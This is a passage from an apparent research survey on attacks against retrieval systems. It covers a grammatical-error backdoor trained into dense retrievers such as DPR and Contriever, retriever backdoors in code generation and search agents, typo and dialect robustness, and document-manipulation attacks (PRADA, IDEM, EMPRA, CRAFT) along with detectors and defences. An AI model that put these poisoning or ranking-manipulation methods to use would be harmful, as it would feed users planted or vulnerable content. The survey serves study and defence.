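They did compare untampered and backdoored versions of Contriever, another dense retriever. For ungrammatical questions, the untampered version put a planted passage in the top five 1.56% of the time, and the backdoored version 8.86% of the time. Most of the effect on Contriever therefore came from the altered training data. The same is very probably true of DPR on SQuAD, where the rate of 52.22% is far above any rate for the untampered Contriever. It is less certain for DPR on CuratedTREC, where the rate was 8.79%.

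The missing test matters more for accuracy. On Natural Questions, the backdoored DPR's accuracy fell from 67.37% to 47.89% when the questions contained errors. Planted passages can't explain the whole drop, because the share of questions with neither a right answer nor a planted passage in the top five also rose, from 32.4% to 38.5%. Errors can make an ordinary retriever less accurate too, so we can't tell how much of the loss the backdoor caused without the untampered DPR's score. An operator could also use the drop to detect the attack, by testing the retriever on badly written questions and comparing its accuracy with that of a trusted one.

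The backdoor lowered Contriever's recall even on clean questions. The share of relevant passages that it found in its top 100 results fell from 81.49% to 76.93%. Long and colleagues describe the clean and backdoored versions as comparable, but an operator who had both might notice the gap.

### Simulated mistakes and real ones

The same kind of program produced the errors in the test questions and the training data. Real users may make different mistakes. They also leave out words on purpose, misspell names and type fragments without grammatical structure.

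Long and colleagues had no figures for errors in search queries. They cite Grammarly data that put the average at 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails, and infer that mistakes are probably common in queries too. These counts cover more than grammar, though, and come from a different kind of writing.

Natural Questions offers some indirect evidence on whether people's own mistakes set off the backdoor, because its questions come from real Google searches. The "clean" questions may still contain such mistakes, since the label means only that the team added no errors. If people often made mistakes that set off the backdoor, the backdoored retriever should have returned more planted passages for these questions than the untampered one did, but both scored 0.53%. Either the questions contain few mistakes of this kind, or natural mistakes set off the backdoor less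 reliably than simulated ones.

The team also used errors from the W&I corpus, which they describe as containing native speakers' mistakes. The success rate was slightly lower than with the students' errors. A more demanding test would train the retriever on errors from one group and test it on unedited queries from another.

### Which errors work

The team also trained retrievers with one type of error at a time. The paper doesn't name the question set for this comparison, so the figures are best compared only with one another.

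| Type of change | Success in top five | Success in top fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Verb form | 20.37% | 29.28% |
| Synonym | 20.18% | 32.09% |
| Article or determiner | 13.19% | 24.21% |
| Noun number | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Preposition | 2.22% | 7.38% |

Verb-form errors worked about nine times as well as preposition errors. This may be because a sentence with a different preposition is often still correct English, so the retriever has a less consistent pattern to learn.

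Replacing a word with a synonym worked as well as using a wrong verb form, even though a synonym usually leaves the sentence grammatical. This suggests that the retriever isn't learning grammar as such. Both changes produce combinations of words that are uncommon in ordinary text, and the retriever may be responding to those combinations.

In other tests, adding more errors to each sentence barely improved the attack. Altering more of the training data generally helped, though not between 15% and 30%. Keeping only the more frequent replacements reduced success considerably, so variety seems to help when the attacker mixes error types. This is hard to reconcile with the strong result for verb forms alone, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

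### Looking for the planted passages

An operator might try to find the planted passages before anyone searches for them. Long and colleagues tested a filter based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each passage of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model computes the average log-likelihood:

(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A low value means that GPT-2 predicted the text poorly. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average, so it gives the same information on another scale.

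The team compared 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages with 100 ungrammatical ones and ten from an earlier attack that computed its passages from the retriever's weights. The scores of the ten computed passages were far from the rest, but those of the ungrammatical passages overlapped with those of the ordinary ones. A few wrong articles and verb endings only slightly change the average score of a 100-word passage, and scores vary widely among ordinary passages. The paper reports the distributions but no detection rate for any threshold, and the team didn't test a newer language model.

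A filter based on embedding norms (the lengths of the embedding vectors) failed in the same way. This filter works against some calculated passages because a longer vector can have a higher inner product with many queries. The grammar backdoor does not depend on long vectors, since it only has to bring ungrammatical questions and passages closer together.

### Correcting the question

The operator can also remove the trigger by paraphrasing the question before the search. Long and colleagues did this with ChatGPT for each ungrammatical question. In the reduced collection, it lowered the top-five success rate from 6.59% to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.15% for clean questions. One paraphrase per question was enough, whereas the defence in *EmoRAG* used five.

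Long and colleagues write in their abstract that tests of three defences show the planted passages to be highly resistant to detection and filtering. That is fair for the two filters, but the third defence, paraphrasing, stopped the attack almost completely, as they acknowledge in the appendix. They object that developers would have to set up paraphrasing in advance and that a paraphrase might change the question's meaning. They don't report accuracy after paraphrasing, so the size of the second problem is unknown.

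The researchers didn't test automatic grammar correction. Their main reason is that a victim wouldn't know that grammatical errors were the trigger. But an operator could correct queries without suspecting a backdoor, because correction may also help people who make honest mistakes.

They also argue that the wide range of replacements makes the pattern hard to summarise. That would be a problem for someone writing rules by hand, but a grammar corrector learns from many kinds of error, including the kinds used in this attack. The team adapted its method of adding errors from a paper on grammar correction, and W&I comes from a competition in the same field. The attack reverses the annotators' corrections to introduce errors, which a corrector would try to fix.

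They also argue that many attacks replace single words in ways that nobody would recognise as grammatical errors. That is true of the synonyms, which a corrector would probably leave alone, but the objection is weaker for the other 1,000 or so replacements, which came from sentences that annotators had marked as wrong. The team says paraphrasing worked because it corrected the errors, so a dedicated corrector would probably stop much of the attack too, and it might change the question less than paraphrasing would. But nobody has tested how many errors it would miss or how often it would damage a correct question.

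Correcting grammar in the training data would prevent the retriever from learning the trigger, but it takes more work, and a corrector could wrongly change quotations, song titles and dialect. Checking a sample might be more practical, because if an attacker alters 20% of the pairs, roughly one in five pairs in the sample will contain errors.

### Getting into the training data

Altering 20% of the Natural Questions training set means changing nearly 12,000 pairs. An attacker could publish a modified copy of a public dataset and hope that developers use it. Many developers download a trained retriever instead of training their own, so it would be simpler for the attacker to train a backdoored model and publish it.

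Two later studies assume this route. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a backdoored retriever for code search. When a request contains a common word such as "file", the retriever ranks code containing a particular identifier, such as a variable name, higher. They planted vulnerable snippets equal to 0.05% of the collection, almost the same share as in the grammar attack, and the snippets reached the top five in 51.29% of cases.

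Li and colleagues also found that more than 40% of the code that language models wrote in the targeted cases was vulnerable. The planted snippets were relevant to the requests. For example, a request about files retrieved code that handles files. This relevance probably made the models more likely to use the snippets than unrelated text such as a skirt advertisement.

Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, question whether attackers can usually plant passages, since an organisation that indexes scientific papers or its own technical manuals controls what goes into the collection. Their attack therefore tampers only with the retriever, adding a backdoor that ranks useful passages low when the question contains a trigger.

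The triggers included the ordinary words "author" and "how". In tests with an AI agent that searches repeatedly before answering, adding a trigger to the question lowered the F1 score of the agent's answers, which measures their overlap with the correct ones, by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On questions without a trigger, the score stayed within two points of the score with the original retriever. Correcting grammar would not remove such a trigger, because the question contains no mistake. Xu and colleagues also found that limited further training could make a backdoor harder for existing detectors to recognise while leaving it functional.

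Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the grammar attack or a defence designed for it. Two defences from 2026 deal with planted passages in general. *RAGuard* trains a dense retriever to resist them, then checks the results for passages with too much influence on the answer. Its tests on Natural Questions used collections in which 10% or more of the documents were planted, over 200 times the share in the grammar attack.

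*ProGRank* (2026) rescores retrieved passages to push planted ones down the list. It normally uses the deployed retriever for this, which could be a weakness if that retriever has the backdoor. It can also use a substitute when the deployed retriever is unavailable. A substitute trained on different data wouldn't have learned to match errors with errors, so it might be the better choice even when the deployed retriever is available.

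## Ordinary spelling and grammar errors in queries and documents

The grammar backdoor depends on altered training data that teaches a retriever to match errors in queries with errors in documents. Errors also affect retrievers trained on ordinary data, but there they usually lower the right document's rank. The size of the drop depends on the model and on which word contains the error.

### Five ways to change a query

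*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) measures how much the performance of eight dense retrievers drops when a query's wording or spelling changes. Two of the models, Contriever and BGE-M3, are BERT-style encoders with 110 million and 561 million parameters. The other six are large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, adapted to produce embeddings. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers, and ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in questions that require reasoning.

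The researchers left the documents alone and changed each query in one of five ways. They reported the loss as a share of the original nDCG@10 score:

loss = (s_original − s_changed) / s_original × 100%

To create misspellings, a program picked one keyword of more than three letters and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped a letter. The table shows the losses for four of the changes on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with short queries.

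| Change | Example | Loss across models |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling one word | "party" becomes "paryt" | about 6% to 42% |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | "come out" becomes "arriving out" | 22% to 27% |
| Paraphrasing | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" becomes "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" | 13% to 20% |
| Removing all function words | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" | 3% to 10% |

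The models differed most in how they handled misspellings. Contriever lost about 42% of its nDCG@10 and BGE-M3 about 17%, while the three general-purpose language models lost 6% to 12%. A single typo lowered Contriever's score from 40.7 out of 100 to about 24, not far above the 21.8 that BM25 scored without typos. The general-purpose models scored about as well on queries with a typo as Contriever did on correctly spelled ones.

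Model size explains part of the gap. On Natural Questions, misspellings caused a 17.4% loss for the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) and a 10.1% loss for the largest (8 billion). But ReasonEmbed, which has the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, lost about 27% on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues suggest that language models learn to handle typos from the noisy web text used in pretraining. If so, ReasonEmbed's later training probably undid some of the benefit.

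The team also found that models with more crowded embeddings, measured by the average cosine between pairs of documents, lost more performance from misspelling. The correlation was 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS MARCO, though the comparison included only seven models. When the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out, the average cosine on a set of financial questions fell from 0.80 to 0.14, but the model didn't become consistently more robust. Crowding therefore seems more useful for predicting which models are sensitive to misspelling than as a target for training.

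Synonyms hurt the newer models about as much as the older ones. Some of that loss may come from errors in the substitutions, which a program chose. For example, "arriving out" is both the wrong word and the wrong verb form, and a person might not understand it either.

### Key words and function words

The damage from a typo depends on how much the misspelled word contributed to the score, whether the typo breaks the word into rare pieces or leaves BM25 without a match. Suppose that "cannes", "festival" and "film" add 9, 5 and 3 points to the right document's BM25 score, and "the" adds 0.1. Misspelling "cannes" removes more than half the total, compared with less than 1% for "the".

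On MS MARCO, removing every function word from a query reduced performance by at most 10%, less than most models lost from one misspelled keyword. However, BGE-M3 lost about 20.5% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, so it evidently relies on function words more than the other models do.

Longer queries also give a model more information to use when the wording changes. Paraphrasing reduced performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, compared with at least 13% on MS MARCO, where they average six. Li and colleagues offer query length as a partial explanation, since the collections also differ in subject and difficulty.

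In the study's closest thing to a pure grammar test, a program swapped two words, turning "who plays the doc in back to the future" into "who back the doc in plays to the future". On Natural Questions, Contriever lost only about 3% and several of the language models lost more, the reverse of the result for spelling. One possible reason is that most of the language models process text from left to right, so moving a word changes how they represent everything after it. However, converting a small Qwen3 model to process text in both directions and retraining it barely helped.

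None of these tests isolates the errors that second-language writers typically make, such as a wrong article or verb ending. Removing all the function words is a much bigger change than dropping one "the", so a single article error probably reduces these retrievers' performance very little. A wrong verb ending changes a content word and might reduce it more.

### Typos and dialects in fact-checking

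Fact-checkers use retrieval to find out whether someone has already checked a claim. People edit claims as they share them, so Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested in *When Claims Evolve* whether retrieval still finds the right fact-check for edited claims. They had GPT-4o rewrite tweets with typos and slang, or in one of four varieties of English, then used GPT-4o again to discard rewrites that changed the claim.

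The table shows the change, in percentage points, in MAP@20, which is higher when the right fact-checks appear near the top of the first 20 results. The figures come from CheckThat22, a set of tweets paired with short fact-checks. The typo figures are for the most heavily edited version of each tweet.

| Retriever | Typos and slang | African American English | Jamaican Patois | Nigerian Pidgin | Singlish |
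|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −15.0 | −9.2 | −6.7 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −13.6 | −6.7 | −10.0 | −5.8 | +0.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −8.5 | −1.3 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

The first two neural models are small encoders, while NV-Embed-v2 is built from a 7-billion-parameter language model. None of the changes affected NV-Embed-v2 much, as with the general-purpose models in the 2026 study. But on a second dataset, where the targets were full articles, it lost between 3.2 and 5.1 points on the dialects.

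Dialects have their own grammar, so these rewrites aren't errors. They also don't isolate the effect of grammar, because Pidgin and Patois differ from standard English in vocabulary and spelling too. The figures do show that a weak retriever serves some users worse than others. Writing a claim in Pidgin reduced all-mpnet-base-v2's performance as much as filling it with typos, so people who share claims in Pidgin would be less likely to see the fact-check.

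Magomere and colleagues recovered some of the loss by reranking the top 50 results with a much larger model. The gap between original and heavily misspelled claims shrank from 15.0 to 5.9 points for BM25 and from 8.4 to 4.7 for all-mpnet-base-v2. Some gap remained partly because a reranker can't add a fact-check that the first stage missed. For NV-Embed-v2, reranking slightly lowered the scores on misspelled claims.

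### A misspelled question to an AI assistant

In a retrieval-augmented system, a typo in a question can affect both the retriever's search for documents and the language model's reading of the question. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the two steps separately. They replaced letters with characters from neighbouring keys in 10% or 25% of a question's words, leaving common function words intact.

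When given the correct passages, the language models mostly recovered from the typos, especially at the 10% level. Without any documents, typos made their answers much worse. On Natural Questions, the whole system's results largely followed the retriever's. For one pairing of retriever and language model, the change in answers at the 25% level correlated at 0.40 with the change in retrieval, but at only 0.03 with the change in answers when the model had the correct passages.

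BM25 withstood typos better than the two dense retrievers in this study, Contriever and a BGE model. BM25 needs exact matches, but a typo in one word does not affect its scores for the others. In a dense retriever, the fragments of a misspelled word can shift the embedding of the whole question. In the fact-checking study, however, BM25 was among the worst, possibly because more of the text was altered. Perçin and colleagues altered at most a quarter of the words, while GPT-4o was allowed to add slang and abbreviations throughout a tweet, which could leave BM25 with few intact words to match.

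### Errors in documents

A random typo usually matters less in a document than in a query because documents tend to repeat their important words. If a passage of average length uses a query term three times, misspelling one of the three reduces that term's BM25 contribution by about 10% with the constants that Li and colleagues set (k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4). Misspelling the term in the query removes the whole contribution, as does misspelling a name in a document that mentions it only once.

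An attacker can do more harm by choosing which words to corrupt than by corrupting words at random. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong et al., 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to choose them, similar to the evolutionary search in *Bad Characters*. The changes are small character errors of the kind found in real documents.

The search has two objectives. One is for the retriever to score the damaged document as relevant to the question, and the other is for the language model to answer incorrectly from it. An attacker needs both because the document does harm only if the retriever returns it and the model then gives a wrong answer.

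This attack tests the worst case. A careless writer may make just as many errors, but they won't all fall on the words that matter most to a particular model and question. The attack also doesn't steer the language model towards a particular wrong answer. Later attacks on retrieval-augmented systems do this by replacing whole tokens, which gives the attacker more control, but the changes no longer look like ordinary typing errors.

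Newer retrievers may be harder to attack this way, but the 2026 study doesn't show whether they are, because Li and colleagues misspelled only queries. Their attack on documents used 50-token passages built from fragments in several languages. Fifty passages built for Contriever reached the top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of queries, while fifty built for GTE reached it for none. Passages built for one retriever succeeded less than 1% of the time on any other. If the same holds for typos, an attacker would need access to the target model or a close copy of it.

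### Whether an error can raise a document

Under BM25, errors in a document nearly always lower its score or leave it almost unchanged. Dropped words can raise it slightly, because BM25 favours shorter documents. In a 56-word passage of average length, leaving out one "the" raises the contribution of a query word that occurs once by about 0.3%, which could break a tie but do little more.

A page with a spelling error can also rank well for people who make the same error, such as a common misspelling of a drug's name. This resembles the surfacing attack with look-alike letters, except that nobody has to copy and paste anything. A search engine that corrects the query's spelling would prevent this.

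Attackers have more scope to promote documents in neural rankers. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRADA, an attack that replaces selected words in a document, lifted documents into the top ten in 78.6% of attempts against a BERT reranker. PRADA's replacements are optimised against the ranker and are not limited to grammatical errors.

No study appears to have used grammatical errors alone to promote a document in an untampered ranker. In the nearest evidence, from Long and colleagues, an untampered Contriever returned a planted passage for 1.56% of ungrammatical questions. That figure alone doesn't show that the errors promoted the passages, which would require a comparison with the same passages without the errors. A search over verb endings and articles might find combinations that raise a dense retriever's score, but such errors give an attacker far fewer options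 than free choice of words.

### Correcting the text or training the model

The simplest remedy is to correct the query before the search. Perçin and colleagues point out that a spelling checker takes extra time and makes mistakes with specialist vocabulary. For example, it often wrongly flags "agentic" as a misspelling.

Shengyao Zhuang and Guido Zuccon did much of the early work on changing retrievers to handle misspelled queries. They showed that BERT-based retrievers were sensitive to misspellings, and their 2022 paper *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers on Queries with Typos* combined two remedies. CharacterBERT builds each word's representation from its letters, so "paryt" still has much in common with "party". Self-teaching trains the retriever to score passages the same way for a misspelled query as for the correctly spelled one.

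Magomere and colleagues compared several remedies on all-mpnet-base-v2. In one, they trained the model to give each original claim and its edited version similar embeddings. In another, they trained it to match claims to fact-checks, without added errors. In a third, GPT-4o rewrote each claim in a standard form before the search. The table gives MAP@20 on CheckThat22.

| Remedy | Before typos | With typos | Before Pidgin | In Pidgin |
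|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Training on edited claims | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Training on the matching task | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting the claim | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Matching task plus rewriting | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Training on edited claims nearly closed the gap for Pidgin but not for typos. This may be because Pidgin has regular patterns that a model can learn, while typos are much less predictable. Training on the matching task improved results on misspelled claims, but it improved results on correctly spelled ones even more, so the gap grew from 8 to 13 points. An operator who looked only at the gap would reject a model that finds more of the right fact-checks for both kinds of claim.

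Rewriting closed both gaps almost completely, but it required a call to a large language model for every claim. Combined with training on the matching task, it also raised MAP@20 from 0.53 to 0.62 on longer claims from a different source. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.64 on these claims without any remedy, though it needs more storage and computing time.

### Hiding words at random

These remedies work best on the kinds of error they were designed for. *RobustMask* aims for a mathematical guarantee that covers any replacement of a limited number of words. The ranker makes many copies of a document, hides a random selection of words in each, scores every copy and averages the scores. If an attacker has changed only a few words, some copies will hide all of them, and those copies get the same score as before the attack.

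Let T be the number of words in the document, k the number that each copy leaves visible, and R the number the attacker has changed. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and only the copies that show a changed word can score differently, so the average can rise by at most Δ. If the document in tenth place leads the one in eleventh by more than Δ, changing R words in any lower document can't lift it into the top ten.

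The next table gives Δ for a passage of 58 words, the average length in MS MARCO.

| Share of words hidden | 1 word changed | 3 words changed | 17 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The guarantee is therefore weak unless the ranker hides most of the text. Liu and colleagues tighten it by multiplying Δ by β, the average score of the copies that show a changed word. This is valid, but β depends on words the attacker hasn't chosen yet, and their algorithm estimates β from the document the defender already has.

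The published bound also contains an extra factor of 1/C(T, k), the probability of drawing one particular selection of words. Δ already accounts for this probability, and a small example shows that the bound is wrong. Suppose a document has two words, each copy shows one of them, and both words score 0. If the attacker replaces one word with another that scores 1, the average rises by 0.5, but the published bound allows a rise of at most 0.25.

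This puts the paper's main certified results in doubt. The paper reports that 58% of queries have a certified top ten, and that more than 20% of top-ten candidates are safe against changes to as much as 30% of their content. If these figures come from the published formula, they aren't proven. In a 58-word passage, 30% is about 17 words, and the simple bound would then require a lead of 0.89 even with 90% of the words hidden. Neighbouring documents in a ranked list will rarely be that far apart.

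The defence still worked against real attacks. PRADA's success rate against the BERT reranker fell from 78.6% to 38.1% with 30% of words hidden, and to 23.8% with 90% hidden. Hiding 60% barely affected ordinary ranking on MS MARCO, lowering MRR@10 from 0.343 to 0.341. The drawback is the extra computation, since the tests averaged results over 50 to 200 copies of each document. The tests didn't include an attack that uses only misspellings.

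In principle, the guarantee covers character changes. It counts altered words, so a word with a typo, a look-alike letter or a wrong verb ending counts once toward the attacker's limit, however many of its characters differ. The guarantee does not cover a missing article, because the proof assumes that the document keeps the same number of words. It also applies only to promotion during reranking, so it does not protect a legitimate page that ranks lower because of a misspelled name, or one that never reached the reranker.

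## Detecting manipulated documents by their fluency and grammar

An operator can also try to detect manipulated documents and discard them before reranking. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, built the first benchmark for this task. The benchmark is an early baseline, with three attacks and language models from 2018 and 2019, but later studies still use several of its detectors.

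### Why earlier attacks left grammatical errors

One of the three attacks is PRADA, the word-replacement attack from the *RobustMask* tests. It finds the words or word pieces that most affect a document's score and replaces them with their neighbours in a word-embedding space. These neighbours tend to occur in similar contexts, but they may have the wrong number, verb form or part of speech. PRADA picks replacements that improve the document's rank, and these can make the sentence ungrammatical.

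PAT adds a few tokens, called a trigger, to the start of the document. Its search favours fluent text, but the tokens must also raise the document's score, and a short string chosen for both may not be a proper sentence. Brittle-BERT, a similar attack that isn't in the benchmark, optimises only for ranking.

*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces the third attack, IDEM, which is designed to avoid these errors. The language model BART writes up to 500 short sentences that connect the query to the document, without being instructed to raise the document's rank. A program then tries each sentence at each position and keeps the best combination of coherence and relevance. The ranking goal therefore affects only the selection among finished sentences, while in PRADA it affects the choice of individual words.

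The IDEM paper ran 100 documents per attack through the grammar checker Grammarly, which found an average of 1.80 errors in each untouched document, 5.51 after PRADA, 3.74 after Brittle-BERT, 2.40 after PAT and about 2.3 after IDEM.

### Four kinds of detector

The benchmark uses short web passages from MS MARCO. For each query and attack, Chen and colleagues picked a passage that a reranker had placed between ranks 51 and 1,000, altered it, and kept the altered version if it ranked higher. This gave them about 144,000 manipulated passages for training and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original.

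The spamicity detector looks for keyword stuffing. It scores each passage from 0 to 1, based mainly on how often terms occur in the passage and how rare they are elsewhere, and flags passages that score above a threshold.

The perplexity detector uses GPT-2, like the filter that Long and colleagues tried on the grammar backdoor. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is the nth root of 1/p, where p is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0005, so the perplexity is (1/0.0005)^(1/4), or about 6.7. If a wrong verb form lowers the third probability from 0.5 to 0.005, the perplexity rises to about 21.

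In a longer text, the same mistake has much less effect. If one token in a 60-token passage becomes a hundred times less likely, the perplexity rises by only 8%, ignoring any effect on the tokens that follow. Twelve such tokens would multiply it by 2.5. A perplexity filter can therefore detect an attack that replaces many words but will usually miss a single wrong article.

The acceptability detector is a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. It was trained on example sentences that linguists use to study grammar, each labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English. It flags passages that resemble the unacceptable sentences, and its training included no examples of attacks.

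The last kind of detector is trained on examples of the attacks. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to distinguish the manipulated passages from the originals. One version of each model received only the passage, and another also received the query.

### Results on single passages

In the simpler of the benchmark's two tasks, a detector judges one passage at a time, and half of the passages are manipulated. The table shows the share of passages each detector flagged. Chen and colleagues tuned or trained every detector on examples of all three attacks. The BERT and RoBERTa versions in the table did not receive the query.

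| Detector | Clean passages flagged | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 28.5% | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% |
| Perplexity | 26.5% | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% |
| Acceptability | 26.2% | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% |
| BERT classifier | 4.2% | 90.7% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 1.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

Perplexity was useful for detecting PRADA's manipulated documents, but it flagged IDEM's passages hardly more often than clean ones. The best threshold for separating IDEM's passages from clean ones was 44.0, but untouched passages in the IDEM study averaged between 37.3 and 50.5, depending on their original rank, so this threshold is bound to flag many of them.

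Spamicity detection showed the opposite pattern, catching IDEM more easily than PRADA. IDEM's sentences tend to repeat words from the query, which makes them look like keyword stuffing, while PRADA swaps words without adding keywords. Using both detectors would catch more attacks but also flag more clean passages.

The trained classifiers look far better, but the next table shows the share of manipulated passages that RoBERTa detected when the attacks were absent from its training.

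| RoBERTa trained on | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA only | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PAT only | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| IDEM only | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% |

The classifier learned to detect passages manipulated by one program and missed nearly all other manipulated passages. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy. The version trained on PRADA classified 66.1% of all test passages correctly, because it recognised almost all the clean passages and the third of the manipulated ones that came from PRADA.

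The acceptability detector worked better on unfamiliar attacks. With a threshold tuned only on PRADA, it caught 82.1% of PAT's passages and 38.8% of IDEM's. PRADA and PAT both produce bad grammar as a side effect, so a detector of bad grammar doesn't need examples of each. However, at that threshold it also flags more than a fifth of clean passages, perhaps partly because the model was trained on single textbook sentences and was applied here to whole passages from the web.

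### Filtering a ranked list

The second task is closer to real use. For each query, BM25 supplied up to 1,000 candidates, of which at most three were manipulated. The detector discarded every passage it flagged, and the reranker ordered the rest. The table shows the effect on MRR@10 and the number of relevant passages lost.

| Filter | MRR@10 | Relevant passages discarded per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
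| No attack, no filter | 0.392 | 0 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 | 0 |
| Spamicity | 0.122 | 74 |
| Perplexity | 0.273 | 31 |
| Acceptability | 0.304 | 26 |
| BERT, passage only | 0.379 | 5 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.384 | 2 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.345 | 13 |

The attacks lowered MRR@10 by 0.032, and the perplexity filter then lowered it by another 0.087, so users would have been better off with the unfiltered results. When Chen and colleagues tuned the perplexity threshold for the best ranking, it rose from 44 to 472, and the filter then caught about 1% of the manipulated passages. The spamicity and acceptability filters also flagged almost nothing at their best settings.

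Filtering with RoBERTa recovered most of the loss, but only for attacks it had been trained on. Giving it the query along with the passage raised its accuracy on single passages from 98.0% to 99.4% but made it a worse filter. Attackers make manipulated passages look relevant, so a classifier that can compare passage and query partly learns to flag relevant passages. With the query, RoBERTa flagged fewer than 1% of clean passages, but these included far more of the passages users were looking for than it flagged without the query.

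### A few planted passages among millions

Detectors look better in a balanced test than in a real collection, where nearly every document is honest. If a share π of the passages is manipulated, and a detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, its precision (the share of flagged passages that are really manipulated) is

precision = πt / [ πt + (1 − π)f ]

A detector that catches 90% of planted passages and flags 5% of clean ones would have a precision of about 95% on a test with equal numbers of each. Against the grammar backdoor, with 10,000 planted passages in a collection of about 21 million, the same detector would find 9,000 planted passages but also flag about 1.05 million clean ones, so its precision would be about 0.85%.

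For half of its alarms to be correct, the assumed detector could wrongly flag only about one clean passage in 2,300. None of the benchmark's detectors comes close to that rate. Even if RoBERTa kept its benchmark rates, catching 97.7% of manipulated passages and wrongly flagging 1.6% of clean ones, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. If two of the assumed detectors made unrelated mistakes, requiring them to agree would reduce wrong flags to 0.25% of clean passages and raise precision to about 13%. But clumsy writing affects both perplexity and acceptability scores, so detectors based on them would often make the same mistakes.

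Checking only the top results is more promising, because manipulated passages are concentrated there. With the backdoored DPR, a planted passage reached the top five for about half of the ungrammatical SQuAD questions, so at least a tenth of those results were planted. If a tenth were planted, the assumed detector's precision would be 67%. Instead of deleting flagged pages, the operator could move them down the list or send them for a second check, so that false alarms do less harm.

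GPT-2's likelihoods could not separate the grammar backdoor's planted passages from ordinary ones. An acceptability detector, which is trained to recognise bad grammar, might do better. Long and colleagues did not try one, and at the benchmark's false-alarm rate it would flag about 5.5 million passages of Wikipedia.

### Attacks with clean grammar

IDEM showed that an attacker could avoid most grammatical errors, and newer attacks have gone further. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) shifts the embeddings of a document's sentences towards the query and the top-ranked document, turns the result back into text, and inserts that text where it fits in the document. The resulting documents had an average perplexity of 35.3, compared with 35.1 for the originals.

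They also ran an acceptability classifier on documents from several attacks. It flagged 94% of Brittle-BERT's documents, 69% of PRADA's and 53% of PAT's, but only 28% of EMPRA's and IDEM's. It also flagged 22% of the original documents, so a flag was very weak evidence of either of the two newer attacks.

The classifier flagged 16% of the documents that GPT-4 had altered, a lower rate than for the originals. In a set with equal numbers of both, a flagged document would therefore more often be an original. The altered documents also scored higher on grammar than the originals, and GPT-4's changes moved 65% of documents from ranks 51–100 into the top ten.

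*Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) describes another attack, in which a language model rewrites parts of a document. The paper compares the full range of perplexities for original and manipulated documents, which is more informative than comparing averages. The two ranges overlapped so much that any threshold would either flag many originals or miss many attacks.

*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called CRAFT, which starts from a large set of sentences that a language model wrote for particular queries. The researchers inserted the sentences into documents, checked the new ranks and trained two other language models on the insertions that worked. Those models can write a sentence for a new document in one attempt.

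The next table compares CRAFT with the earlier attacks. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found the errors, and the acceptability score runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often each attack moved a document from ranks 51–100 into the top ten.

| Attack | Errors per document | Perplexity | Acceptability | Reached top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 2.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 | – |
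| PRADA | 8.5 | 118.4 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Brittle-BERT | 5.6 | 135.3 | 0.2 | 12.9% |
| PAT | 3.4 | 54.7 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| IDEM | 2.4 | 43.7 | 0.7 | 32.1% |
| EMPRA | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.6 | 43.5% |
| *Attack-in-the-Chain* | 2.1 | 46.5 | 0.6 | 34.5% |
| CRAFT (Qwen version) | 2.2 | 44.8 | 0.7 | 37.0% |
| CRAFT (Llama version) | 2.2 | 42.5 | 0.8 | 44.5% |

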